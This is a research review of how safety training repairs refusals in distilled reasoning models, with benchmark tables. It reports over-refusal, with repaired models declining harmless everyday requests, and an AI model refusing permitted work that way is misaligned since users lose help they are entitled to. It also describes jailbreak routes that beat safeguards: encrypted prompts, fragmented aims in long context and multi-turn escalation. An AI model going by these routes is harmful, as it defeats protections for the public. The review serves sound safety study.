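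The source of that ability is less clear. Only the 70B model started from an Instruct model, so Meta's and Alibaba's instruction training can't be the source for the other five, including the 32B model, which did just as well with an empty trace. The remaining possible sources are pretraining and DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, which included some fine-tuning data reused from its chat model V3. If the reused data included refusals with little or no reasoning, an empty trace might prompt the student to imitate them.

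Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong safety "instinct" that unsafe reasoning overrides. But longer reasoning also made all six models safer than normal reasoning did, so reasoning in itself evidently doesn't suppress refusals.

A model that refuses by instinct may also be poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With an empty trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 89.2% on WildJailbreak, while *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports 56.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The distilled model probably refuses almost anything suspicious, since it is unlikely to understand disguised requests so much better than a model Alibaba had trained to refuse. Jiang and colleagues tested the trace settings only on harmful requests, so their results can't show whether it also refuses harmless ones. In a suggestive example from *When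 Thinking Backfires* (2025), Qwen3-4B was asked for a high-risk strategy for trading GameStop shares with borrowed money. It refused with thinking off and answered with thinking on. The request is reckless, but many people would not consider it harmful.

### A check for harm inside the trace

The R1-ACT dataset is built on the idea of reactivation. Before creating it, In and colleagues tested whether distilled models could recognize harm. They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless WildJailbreak prompts and asked whether each prompt was harmful. They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words "harmful" and "benign". The 7B and 8B R1-Distill models distinguished the two kinds of prompt about as well as the Qwen and Llama Instruct models did.

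The instruction to judge each request before responding, described earlier, reduced R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's compliance with harmful requests to 54.6% without further training. After training on all 40,000 SafeChain examples, the model complied with 71.4% of harmful requests without the instruction and 44.7% with it. The one-sentence instruction alone therefore reduced compliance more than training on SafeChain, which includes nearly 18,000 harmful requests with safe responses. This is hard to explain if the model mainly lacked knowledge of what is harmful.

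R1-ACT puts a similar check into the training data. In and colleagues describe a set of 1,000 examples, 900 harmful and 100 harmless, while *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* lists 959. Each trace has three steps:

1. It restates the request, using the first sentence of the original SafeChain trace.
2. It judges whether the request is harmful and gives a reason in one sentence, which GPT-4o wrote.
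3. For a harmless request, it plans a response. For a harmful one, a fixed sentence declares that no further consideration is necessary.

The harmful examples contain no answers, and therefore no refusals, yet models trained on them still apologize and decline in the usual way. The wording and the decision to refuse must therefore come from earlier training. This is some of the best evidence for reactivation, but it applies only to the refusal itself, because the dataset does include 900 examples of GPT-4o judging a request harmful.

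In and colleagues also trained the models on partial versions of the data. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with, averaged over three test sets, and the percentage of harmless requests it complied with on XSTest.

| Training data | Harmful, 7B | Harmful, 8B | Harmless, 7B | Harmless, 8B | Reasoning accuracy, 7B | Reasoning accuracy, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
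| None | 79.2% | 79.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| Refusals without the three steps | 3.3% | 2.1% | 54.8% | 65.2% | 55.8% | 54.1% |
| Three steps, harmful requests only | 4.1% | 7.8% | 22.4% | 25.2% | 69.8% | 58.7% |
| Three steps, with 100 harmless requests | 17.1% | 9.8% | 69.6% | 88.0% | 69.5% | 59.8% |

The third row is hard to explain by reactivation alone. These models could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones before training, and the training data included instructions to make that judgment. But every example they saw reached the same verdict, and after training they refused about three quarters of XSTest's harmless prompts.

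A possible explanation is that training changed the threshold for refusal without changing the underlying knowledge. Suppose a model correctly ranks a harmful request above a harmless one, giving them a 60% and a 30% probability of being harmful. If training on harmful examples adds 2 to the log-odds of both, the probabilities become 92% and 76%. The ranking is unchanged, but a model that refuses anything above 50% now refuses both requests instead of only the harmful one.

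Adding 100 harmless examples corrected most of this in the 8B model. A hundred examples are unlikely to teach a model much about the many kinds of harmless request, which also suggests that the model was drawing on existing knowledge. But the correction was incomplete. The 7B model still refused to explain how to kill a Python process, and it helped with a dangerous chemistry question after the user described the experiment as educational.

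### Looking inside the models

If the models already have the ability to refuse, it should be possible to find it. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* first tested three kinds of prompt. The prompts reduced R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's rate of harmful responses on JBB-Behaviors from 45% to 23–34%, but lowered its accuracy on school mathematics by 5 to 11 points.

The researchers then deleted weights that seemed important only for reasoning. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input, once on reasoning problems and once on safety examples, and deleted those that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning but outside the top 30% for safety. The models became clearly safer, while deleting a random 20% of the network had little effect. The researchers conclude that overactive reasoning had been masking the models' safety mechanisms.

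The comparison with random deletion is weaker than it looks, because only the targeted method protected the weights most important for safety. A fairer control would protect those weights and delete others at random. The researchers also chose the two cutoffs using JBB-Behaviors, one of the tests on which they reported the improvement.

Their method of repairing the full model, SafeReAct, is more convincing. It uses LoRA to make the model's internal states on harmful requests resemble those of the reduced model when that model is also reminded to avoid harmful content. A second objective keeps the full model's states on mathematics problems close to what they were. SafeReAct uses no written refusals, so, like self-generated safety data, it can draw only on what the model already contains. Harmful responses on JBB-Behaviors fell to 0% or 1% in all four models in the main comparison, and mathematics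 scores fell by no more than two points. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by at most two points, although the researchers detected refusals by searching for standard phrases, which can miss less obvious refusals.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for the point in a reasoning trace where refusal becomes unlikely. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, to output the probability of a refusal, then applied it to each token of the trace. In poorly aligned models such as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the refusal score rose, stayed high through much of the trace and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety records showed little or no drop.

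To find the cause, they measured how each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, affected the refusal score at that point. Disabling the 3% of heads that lowered the score most brought attack success rates below 10%. This is good evidence that a small part of the network contributes to unsafe answers. But they tested the altered models only on harmful requests, so disabling the heads may also have made the models refuse harmless ones.

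The probe may detect harmful subjects rather than an intention to refuse. Its refusals came from AdvBench's harmful requests and its ordinary answers from UltraChat, a set of general conversations, so a classifier could separate them by subject alone. The high score during the trace would then mean that the model recognizes the subject as harmful. That would be useful evidence of existing knowledge, but it wouldn't show that the model was about to refuse.

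Yin and colleagues also chose training data by the size of the drop, selecting the 700 examples whose score fell most between the trace and its end. Training on these cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's attack success rate on JBB-Behaviors from 31.2% to 3.0%, compared with 1.0% for the full set of 40,000. They take this as a sign that the models need only a few well-chosen examples. But they did not test a random set of 700, and Wang and colleagues had found that 1,000 random SafeChain examples worked almost as well as 40,000.

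### The first sentences of the trace

Other studies suggest that the outcome is often settled much earlier. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeKey*, read 30 responses that R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave to harmful requests and 30 from a version trained on STAR-1. Every response began by restating the request. In 86.7% of the original model's responses and all of the trained model's, the next sentence indicated whether the response would be safe, for example by expressing concern or by starting work on the task.

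The group also collected 148 restatements from cases where a jailbreak had succeeded against the trained model. The same model, shown only the restatement, judged the request unsafe 80.4% of the time. This resembles what Mao and colleagues found in R1, which usually noticed a risk before complying anyway. But all 148 requests were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. GPT-4o scored only 59.9%, and an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be a better judge of harm, so a bias toward answering "unsafe" seems a more plausible explanation.

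Zhou and colleagues then tried to make the models use their restatements. During part of the training, they hid the original request and had the model predict the key sentence from its restatement alone. They also trained the model so that its internal states showed more clearly whether the request was safe. The 7B model gave harmful responses to 42.0% of WildJailbreak prompts after ordinary STAR-1 training and 22.4% after this training, which used the same examples. So the model could learn more about safety from those examples than it had through ordinary fine-tuning. Its score for answering harmless XSTest prompts also fell, from 77.2% to 70.4%, so some of the gain may come from refusing more in general.

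Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that small differences in the first sentence of a reasoning trace can affect whether the model complies. They chose requests that R1-Distill-Llama-8B sometimes refused and sometimes answered, fixed the first sentence of the trace, and let the model continue. For a request for help with identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the trace began with the model trying to figure out how someone might do it, and 0.00 when it began with the model observing that someone was asking how to do it.

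The same two openings scored 1.00 and 0.13 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its base model comes from a different developer, but DeepSeek trained both distilled models on the same examples. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both learned the pattern from those examples. If so, some of the behavior that safety data reactivate comes from DeepSeek's training.

Ri and colleagues place the decision to refuse or comply even earlier. In four reasoning models from other developers, they trained a probe on the internal state at the first token of the trace. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random refusal above a random compliance, was between 0.84 and 0.95. They tested harmful and harmless requests both together and separately, so the probe was not just detecting a harmful subject. After the first 20% of a trace, different continuations rarely changed whether the model refused.

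This doesn't rule out an effect of the opening sentence, since Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests on which the model was undecided. Both results make it doubtful that the models use a long trace to work out whether a request is harmful. They also fit the Tsinghua–Huawei group's finding that brief traces protect about as well as long ones.

### Ten examples, and what they fail to restore

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports the most extreme test of reactivation, in which s1.1-7B, a reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on ten examples from each of three datasets. The safety rate is an average over JBB-Behaviors, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

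| Dataset | Safety, 10 examples | Safety, full set | Harmless prompts answered, 10 examples | Harmless prompts answered, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 89.3% | 99.5% | 51.8% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 30.2% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 88.4% | 98.4% | 43.8% | 81.2% |

Before safety training, the model had a safety rate of 38.3% and answered every harmless prompt. Ten examples are too few to teach a model to refuse across eight categories of harm, so it must already have had the ability. The paper concludes that safety training mainly activates latent knowledge.

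The last two columns support a narrower conclusion, that training on ten STAR-1 examples restored the model's habit of refusing, with little sign of judgment about when to refuse. After this training, the model answered fewer than a third of XSTest's harmless prompts. Only the full R1-ACT set, which includes harmless requests, restored much of that judgment.

Refusing obvious requests is also weak evidence that a model understands difficult ones. Zhou and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on STAR-1 together with its 915 harmless examples. This eliminated 92% of the model's harmful responses on StrongREJECT but only 36% on WildChat, whose requests are less blunt. If training had activated a general understanding of harm, harmful responses on WildChat should have fallen further. The model may lack the knowledge to recognize the harder cases, or it may need different examples to use the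 knowledge it has.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A cleaner test would start with two versions of the same model, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Researchers would train both on the same reasoning examples, then add 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 safety traces. They would leave some categories of harm, such as privacy violations, out of the safety data, then test the models on those categories and on harmless requests that resemble them.

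If the data reactivate earlier instruction training, the student made from the Instruct model should need far fewer examples than the other student. If they reactivate knowledge from pretraining, both students should improve at a similar rate and also do well on the categories missing from the data. If the data teach what is harmful, both should improve mainly on the categories they have seen.

No one seems to have run this experiment, but some come close. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* trained two models on SafeChain: R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which comes from a base model, and OpenThinker-7B, which comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Harmful responses on JBB-Behaviors fell from 45% to 8% in R1-Distill and from 43% to 9% in OpenThinker, so earlier instruction training made no visible difference. However, R1-Distill's base model had specialized mathematical pretraining,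 and the two models learned to reason from different data.

Huang and colleagues' results in *Safety Tax* point the other way. Their SafeChain sample helped s1.1-32B, which comes from an Instruct model, much more than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which doesn't. But it did nothing for LIMO-32B, which also comes from an Instruct model. The models also differ in how much reasoning training they had, which could matter more than the type of model they started from.

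*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports an experiment close to one half of the proposed design. It mixed random subsets of STAR-1 into s1.1-7B's reasoning data and restarted training from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A very small amount of safety data was enough to restore the model's safeguards. Repeating the experiment with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B would supply the missing comparison.

Testing the role of pretraining would require two base models with different safety pretraining. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), which studies whether other models can reuse safety learned in pretraining, uses a suitable pair: SafeLM-1.7B, whose pretraining included safety data, and SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same size. Training both on the same reasoning data and then the same safety traces would show how much of the repair depends on what the base model learned in pretraining.

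## Where the repaired models still fail

Most of the safety scores so far come from single English requests that contain the harmful aim, sometimes disguised by a jailbreak, and most of the training data have the same form. A dataset that closes the gap between two developers' models on such tests may not close it when a model has to work out the aim from a long document, or when the aim emerges gradually over a conversation.

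Protection varies widely even among jailbreaks, so the jailbreak averages from *STAR-S* combine very different results. Before safety training, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B responded safely to about 13% of prompts under both DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, and CodeChameleon, which encrypts it inside a programming task. After training on STAR-1, the safety rate rose to 99.8% for DeepInception but only 24.4% for CodeChameleon. With RealSafe-R1's instruction, the rates were 100% and 35.2%. An encrypted request has no alarming words until the model decodes it, which may be why the training helped so little against CodeChameleon. The RealSafe-R1 models also remained partly vulnerable to PAIR, even though they refused many harmless requests.

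### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on requests whose aim is never stated in one place (*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*). As a harmless example, a document might mention a birthday on Friday on one page and a locked room full of balloons on another. A reader could infer that someone is planning a surprise party, although this is never stated outright.

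The group took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and made four versions of each. One contains the whole request. The others split it into two complementary fragments, three fragments that depend on each other in sequence, or four fragments from which the model must first deduce a missing link. Every version ends with the same neutral instruction to describe the procedure. The group presented the fragments alone or scattered them through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books.

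A judge model then compared each response with the original request and scored it from 1 to 5. Only a 5, meaning complete fulfillment, counted as unsafe, so partial help counted as safe. So did a confused answer from a model that had failed to combine the fragments.

Fu and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and two repaired versions of it, one trained on STAR-1 and the other with SafePath. SafePath trains a model to begin its trace with a fixed eight-token safety reminder and leaves the rest to the model. *SAFEPATH* (2025) reports that in its own tests on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the method reduced harmful responses by up to 90.0% and blocked 83.3% of jailbreak attempts.

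The table gives safety rates, except for the last row.

| Test | Untreated model | With STAR-1 | With SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 72.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Two fragments | 29.0% | 56.0% | 78.0% |
| Three fragments | 26.3% | 52.0% | 84.0% |
| Four fragments | 47.5% | 57.0% | 85.0% |
| Average for fragments | 34.2% | 55.0% | 82.3% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 1.6% | 36.4% | 41.2% |

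Both repairs eliminated unsafe responses when the text contained the whole request. When the models had to assemble the request from fragments, 18% of the SafePath model's responses and 45% of the STAR-1 model's were still unsafe. These rates were 73% and 32% lower than the original model's.

Some of this improvement may come from a general readiness to refuse, since both models also refused more than a third of XSTest's harmless prompts. The group had another model check the fragments, and it found some sign of harm in at least one fragment for 54% of the split requests. A model could refuse those requests by reacting to alarming words, without working out the requests' aim.

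The untreated model's relatively high score with four fragments is also suspicious. This version is the hardest to piece together, so a 7B model may often have failed to assemble the instructions and been counted as safe. Fu and colleagues found that two OpenAI models and one Google model could assemble equivalent harmless instructions, with a success rate of at least 95% for nearly all fragmented versions, but they did not run this check on R1-Distill.

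The weakness extends beyond the repaired models. Across 15 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, the average safety rate without surrounding text was 100% for whole requests and about 55% for fragmented ones. With 64,000 tokens of surrounding text, the rates were 95% and 42%. Most of the drop therefore comes from having to infer the request's aim from fragments, and long surrounding text lowers the rates further.

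OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b had an average safety rate on fragmented requests of 89% without surrounding text, 67% with 16,000 tokens of it and 48% with 64,000. The table of repaired models doesn't specify the length of the surrounding text, so STAR-1 may have closed 38%, 64% or 151% of the gap to GPT-oss-20b, depending on which length matches. For whole requests, it closed about 100% of the gap at every length. The same repair can look complete on whole requests and quite partial on fragmented ones, even though both tests use the same 100 harmful aims.

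With 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-oss-120b's safety rate rose from 12% at its lowest reasoning setting to 63% at its highest. Brief reasoning traces were enough in the Tsinghua–Huawei tests, perhaps because the harm was visible in the request. A model that has to piece together the harmful aim may need to check safety again after doing so.

This could explain why SafePath did better than STAR-1 despite training on so little text. *SAFEPATH* reports that its models sometimes repeated the safety reminder later in a trace when a prompt was highly adversarial, although they were not trained to do so. Fu and colleagues did not examine the repaired models' traces, so this explanation is untested.

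### Refusing everyday requests

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* measured over-refusal on 500 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset whose prompts are more ordinary than XSTest's. It compared how often models refused these instructions and 313 harmful StrongREJECT requests, before and after LoRA training on SafeChain or R2D (the *Reasoning-to-Defend* method with labeled steps).

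To combine the two refusal rates, the paper uses the F1 score:

precision = harmful requests refused ÷ all requests refused

recall = harmful requests refused ÷ all harmful requests

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

After R2D training, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 262 of the 313 harmful requests and 191 of the 500 harmless ones. Its recall was 83.7%, its precision was 57.8% (262 of 453 refusals), and its F1 score was 68.4%.

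| Model | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, SafeChain | Harmless refused, R2D | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, R2D | F1, before | F1, R2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.0% | 9.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% | 83.7% | 48.4% | 68.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 47.1% | 91.9% | 61.1% | 69.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 37.2% | 49.4% | 94.2% | 61.0% | 74.3% |
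| Qwen3-4B | 16.8% | 8.6% | 50.0% | 74.0% | 90.6% | 73.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 11.0% | 71.8% | 73.6% | 98.5% | 76.5% | 62.9% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 37.6% | 33.0% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 68.8% |

R2D made all six models refuse most harmful requests, but they also refused between 37% and 72% of everyday instructions. The F1 score rose for the DeepSeek and Skywork models and fell for both Qwen3 models, which had started out refusing far more of the harmful requests than the others.

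The repair looks less complete when harmless requests are also counted. R2D closed 126% of the gap between R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B in harmful requests refused, but only 71% of the gap in F1.

Even the F1 score penalizes excessive refusal too lightly. A model that refused all 813 requests would score 55.6%, better than the untreated 7B model. The score also depends on the proportion of harmful requests. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, about 98% of the requests the R2D-trained 7B model refused would be harmless.

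However, the absolute refusal rates may be overestimates. It is hard to believe that untreated Qwen3-4B refuses one in six everyday instructions, and the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, may have counted some poor or incomplete answers as refusals.

SafeChain's results on harmful requests are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. Its refusal rates for SafeChain are identical to the attack success rates it reports elsewhere for the same models and requests, when each pair should add up to 100%. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate after SafeChain training is therefore either 40.7% or 59.3%, both well below the original 73.6%. This agrees with *ThinkSafe*'s finding that SafeChain makes Qwen3 less safe. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's refusal rate either fell from 47.1% to 38.8% or rose to 61.2%, and the rise fits the other studies better.

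Refusing more everyday requests did not reliably protect the models against unfamiliar attacks. R2D cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's attack success rate from 59.3% to 8.6% on a set of ready-made PAIR prompts, but on WildJailbreak's disguised requests the rate barely changed, from 64.4% to 65.0%. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's WildJailbreak rate rose slightly, from 59.2% to 61.6%. Both models had also become much less useful for ordinary tasks.

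### Safety tests in Chinese

Zhang, Lei and colleagues at China Unicom, a telecommunications company, tested and repaired the distilled models in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). They used CHiSafetyBench, which has multiple-choice questions that test whether a model recognizes risky content and open questions that it should decline. The benchmark covers discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of rights, requirements for particular services, and violations of values, such as inciting separatism.

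The group built a training set of about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with reasoning examples meant to preserve the models' skills. It used this set to update all the parameters of R1 and its six students. The table shows averages for the students and for six Instruct models from Alibaba and Meta.

| Measure | Instruct models | R1-Distill models | R1-Distill after training |
|---|---|---|---|
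| Risky content identified correctly | 76.2% | 74.0% | 83.1% |
| Risky questions refused | 60.7% | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| Responsible responses, with positive guidance | 55.6% | 50.7% | 65.9% |
| Harmful responses | 5.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

With R1 included, the refusal rate rose from 60.5% to 68.9%. The paper reports this as a gain of 18.39 points, but the difference is 8.39. Most reasoning scores changed little, though some programming scores fell by up to 4.1 points. The evaluation did not measure over-refusal, so the models might also refuse more harmless questions.

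The paper presents the Instruct models as the students' starting points, although DeepSeek lists base models for five of the six. The figures are still useful for comparing developers, and they show almost no gap to close. The R1-Distill models refused only 1.3 points less often than the Instruct models and gave fewer harmful responses. Training closed 586% of the refusal gap, but that percentage means very little because the gap was so small.

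The contrast is clearest for the two models built on Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's Instruct model and DeepSeek's distilled one. On StrongREJECT, Wang and colleagues found Meta's model 39.9 points safer. On CHiSafetyBench, the two refused similar shares of risky questions (60.7% and 59.4%), and DeepSeek's model was better at identifying risky content (76.5% against 69.2%). Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples included many Chinese instructions, which made up for the limited Chinese in Llama's pretraining. The tests also differ in subject and format, so language is only one possible reason for the different results.

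This study shows that supervised data can improve scores on a Chinese test when the data cover similar subjects. It doesn't show whether a model repaired with STAR-1 or SafeChain, both tested mainly in English, would also be safer in Chinese.

### Longer conversations

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* includes a small test of SafeChain and STAR-1 models in conversations. The attack, Crescendo, begins with a harmless question and moves toward a harmful goal, building on the model's earlier answers. GPT-4o generated the attacker's messages, with up to eight turns for each of ten tasks. An attack counted as successful if any response fulfilled the task.

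| Size | Untreated R1-Distill | SafeChain | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 8B | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 14B | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 32B | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average | 52.5% | 32.5% | 22.5% |

Both datasets helped in multi-turn conversations, although their examples are mostly single requests. STAR-1 helped the smaller models much more than the larger ones. After training on it, the 7B and 8B models resisted all nine attacks that had worked on them before. The models at the two larger sizes resisted only six of the twelve that had worked on them, and three attacks that had failed before now succeeded.

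The smaller models' perfect scores may be partly due to over-refusal, since a model that refuses the harmless opening questions never reaches the harmful ones. In the same paper, the 7B and 8B STAR-1 models refused 30.0% and 21.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with about 10% for the 14B and 32B models. The test also had only ten tasks, so zero successful attacks is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 30%.

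Several tasks are barely harmful, such as writing a profane rant about inflation or a story in which one man cuts another in a fight. These two tasks and a blog post about a politician's cognitive decline accounted for five of the nine successful attacks on STAR-1 models. The most clearly dangerous task that any model completed was writing instructions for an incendiary weapon. The attack succeeded on that task against all four untreated models, all four SafeChain models and one STAR-1 model. STAR-1 therefore provided a good deal of protection against that kind of request in conversation, while SafeChain provided none. The test includes no models from other developers, so it can't show how much either dataset narrowed any gap with them.

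### Models that use tools

No published study appears to have tested R1-Distill models repaired with SafeChain, STAR-1 or RealSafe-R1 as agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by operating software tools. The nearest evidence comes from *STAR-S*, which trained Qwen3-14B on the model's own corrected reasoning, using only single-turn requests, and then tested it on Agent-SafetyBench.

The safety rate rose from 67.6% to 93.7% on tasks without interaction with an environment, and from 34.9% to 65.1% on tasks with interaction. The gains in percentage points are similar, but training eliminated 80% of the unsafe results in the first group and 46% in the second. So safety training on ordinary requests can carry over to tool use, though this model still behaved unsafely in about a third of the interactive tasks.

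*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) argues that methods designed for chat fail in agents because they supervise the final response, while the harm occurs in intermediate actions such as opening a file or entering a password. It instead trains models with reinforcement learning to check each planned step before acting or refusing. Safety traces supervise some of the text before an answer, but the datasets described here contain no sequences of tool calls in which a model could practice stopping midway.

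Reasoning models may need such practice more than others. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in a realistic tool-use setting. The Instruct version refused 74.4% of the time and the thinking version 27.2%. This 47-point gap is larger than the one between Meta's and DeepSeek's 8B models on StrongREJECT. The paper suggests that training for complex planning may have weakened the model's earlier safety training.

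## What these experiments can say about a developer's training

If STAR-1 makes a DeepSeek model as safe as one of Alibaba's, it is tempting to conclude that Alibaba's model was safer because Alibaba had trained it on similar data. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training model A on a safety dataset raises it to model B's level of safety.
2. B's developer trained B on data of this kind, and A's developer left such data out.
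3. The data therefore explain the gap between A and B.

The experiments support the first premise for several datasets and models, at least on plainly stated requests. The second premise is about what happened inside a company, so no experiment on model A can test it. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because B's developer may also have done something else that would have been enough on its own.

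### Several ways to close the same gap

If adding safety-reasoning data to a distilled model makes it as safe as a developer's model, the experiment shows that such data is sufficient to reach that level of safety. The developer may have reached it by a different method.

The distilled models show that a repair can work without resembling anything the other developer did. An empty reasoning trace closed 106% of the StrongREJECT gap between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Alibaba's QwQ, without any training. This result doesn't suggest that Alibaba made QwQ safe by emptying its traces, since QwQ writes long ones. Reinforcement learning on STAR-1's requests also made a distilled model much safer, as did SafeReAct, which uses no written refusals.

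Model B's safety could come from reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's deliberative alignment combines with SFT, or from pretraining. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, some web pages in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If some of those answers were refusals, the base model may have learned to imitate them before any safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic documents to the pretraining data improved a model's alignment, and that this complemented later training. Its subject is alignment in general, so it is better evidence that pretraining matters than of how much pretraining affects refusals.

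When two kinds of training overlap, the credit that each one gets depends on how the experiment is done. Suppose a developer can use safety SFT data, safety RL, both or neither, with these made-up safety rates:

| | Without safety RL | With safety RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety SFT data | 50% | 95% |
| With safety SFT data | 95% | 98% |

The gap between model A, which had neither, and model B, which had both, is 48 points. Adding the data to A gains 45 points (94% of the gap), but removing the data from B loses only 3 points (6%). The data are therefore enough to produce nearly all of B's safety, yet B would be almost as safe without them. Averaging the two effects credits the data with 24 points, half of the gap. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, but it is a convention for sharing credit and adds no information about how B became safe.

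Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern, with STAR-1 helping DeepSeek's 7B model far more than Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's small gain can't show where its existing safety came from.

The side effects of safety training are a better clue to how a developer trained its model. If Alibaba had made QwQ safe with a dataset like RealSafe-R1's, QwQ should also refuse many harmless requests. It refused far fewer than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did after RealSafe training, so Alibaba probably didn't rely on a large set of refusals alone. It could still have mixed refusals with many harmless examples, which academic groups have found makes models less likely to refuse harmless requests.

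### What Alibaba discloses about Qwen3

Qwen3 was the safer model in most of the comparisons between developers, so the second premise is largely a claim about how Alibaba trained it. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training after pretraining for the largest models:

1. SFT on long solutions to mathematics, programming, logic and science problems, with QwQ-32B generating the candidate solutions.
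2. RL on 3,995 difficult problems with checkable answers.
3. SFT on a mixture of reasoning examples and ordinary responses, including creative writing, question answering and role-playing.
4. RL on more than 20 kinds of task, covering instruction following, formatting, human preferences, tool use and specialized uses such as answering from retrieved documents.

The description mentions no safety data and no reward for harmlessness. Alibaba's "alignment" tests measure instruction following, writing and how well responses match people's preferences, not refusal of harmful requests. Yet Qwen3-14B complied with only 4% of plain AdvBench requests in the Tsinghua–Huawei study, so it must have learned to refuse somewhere in its training.

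The first stage is an unlikely source of refusals, because Alibaba removed questions whose answers it couldn't easily verify. The ordinary responses in the third stage could include refusals. In the fourth stage, Alibaba used a reward model trained on human preferences, and people may have preferred refusals to harmful answers. Both explanations are plausible, but *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives no evidence for either.

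Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and several other small models from larger Qwen3 models instead of putting them through these four stages. The small models first trained on responses that the larger ones had written. They then wrote their own responses, and training moved their next-token probabilities toward those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. Distillation took about a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process.

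Several comparisons in the safety experiments are between two distilled models. DeepSeek's students learned to reason from a checkpoint that had not yet been trained for harmlessness. Alibaba's students seem to have learned from finished models. If those teachers already refused harmful requests, the students could have inherited the behavior without any safety dataset of their own.

*ThinkSafe*'s StrongREJECT results fit this explanation for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which were about as safe as Qwen3-32B, but not for Qwen3-1.7B, which was much less safe. Even if the 8B and 14B models got their safety from a teacher, the results don't show how the teacher became safe.

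### What DeepSeek and others disclose

DeepSeek, whose distilled models are much less safe, discloses more about its safety training than Alibaba does. Besides the data for its safety reward model, *DeepSeek-R1* lists 12,000 questions for testing harmlessness during RL. R1 may have seen only a fraction of them. DeepSeek used the preference rewards in the last 400 steps. If each step had 32 questions, as in the earlier RL stage, those steps covered 12,800 questions of all kinds, including mathematics and ordinary requests for help.

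DeepSeek did substantial safety work on R1 that it did not repeat for the R1-Distill models. Their low safety is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek lacked the data or expertise to make a safer model. It may only reflect when DeepSeek collected the teacher's responses and its decision to stop after SFT.

DeepSeek's own results on public tests also show how much a gap can depend on one type of request. R1 scored within four points of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on five of six tests, but on the sixth, HarmBench, it scored 35.0% to the Qwen model's 83.0%. DeepSeek attributes the low score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song. Training R1 to refuse such requests might close much of the HarmBench gap without making the model any safer on requests about weapons or fraud.

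R1's HarmBench score rose from 35.0% to 89.3% when DeepSeek added the filter it uses in its own online service. The filter checks each conversation against a list of keywords and sends suspicious ones to DeepSeek-V3 to review against written safety standards. People who download R1 don't get this protection. A gap in safety scores between two companies' online services can therefore have little to do with how either company trained its model.

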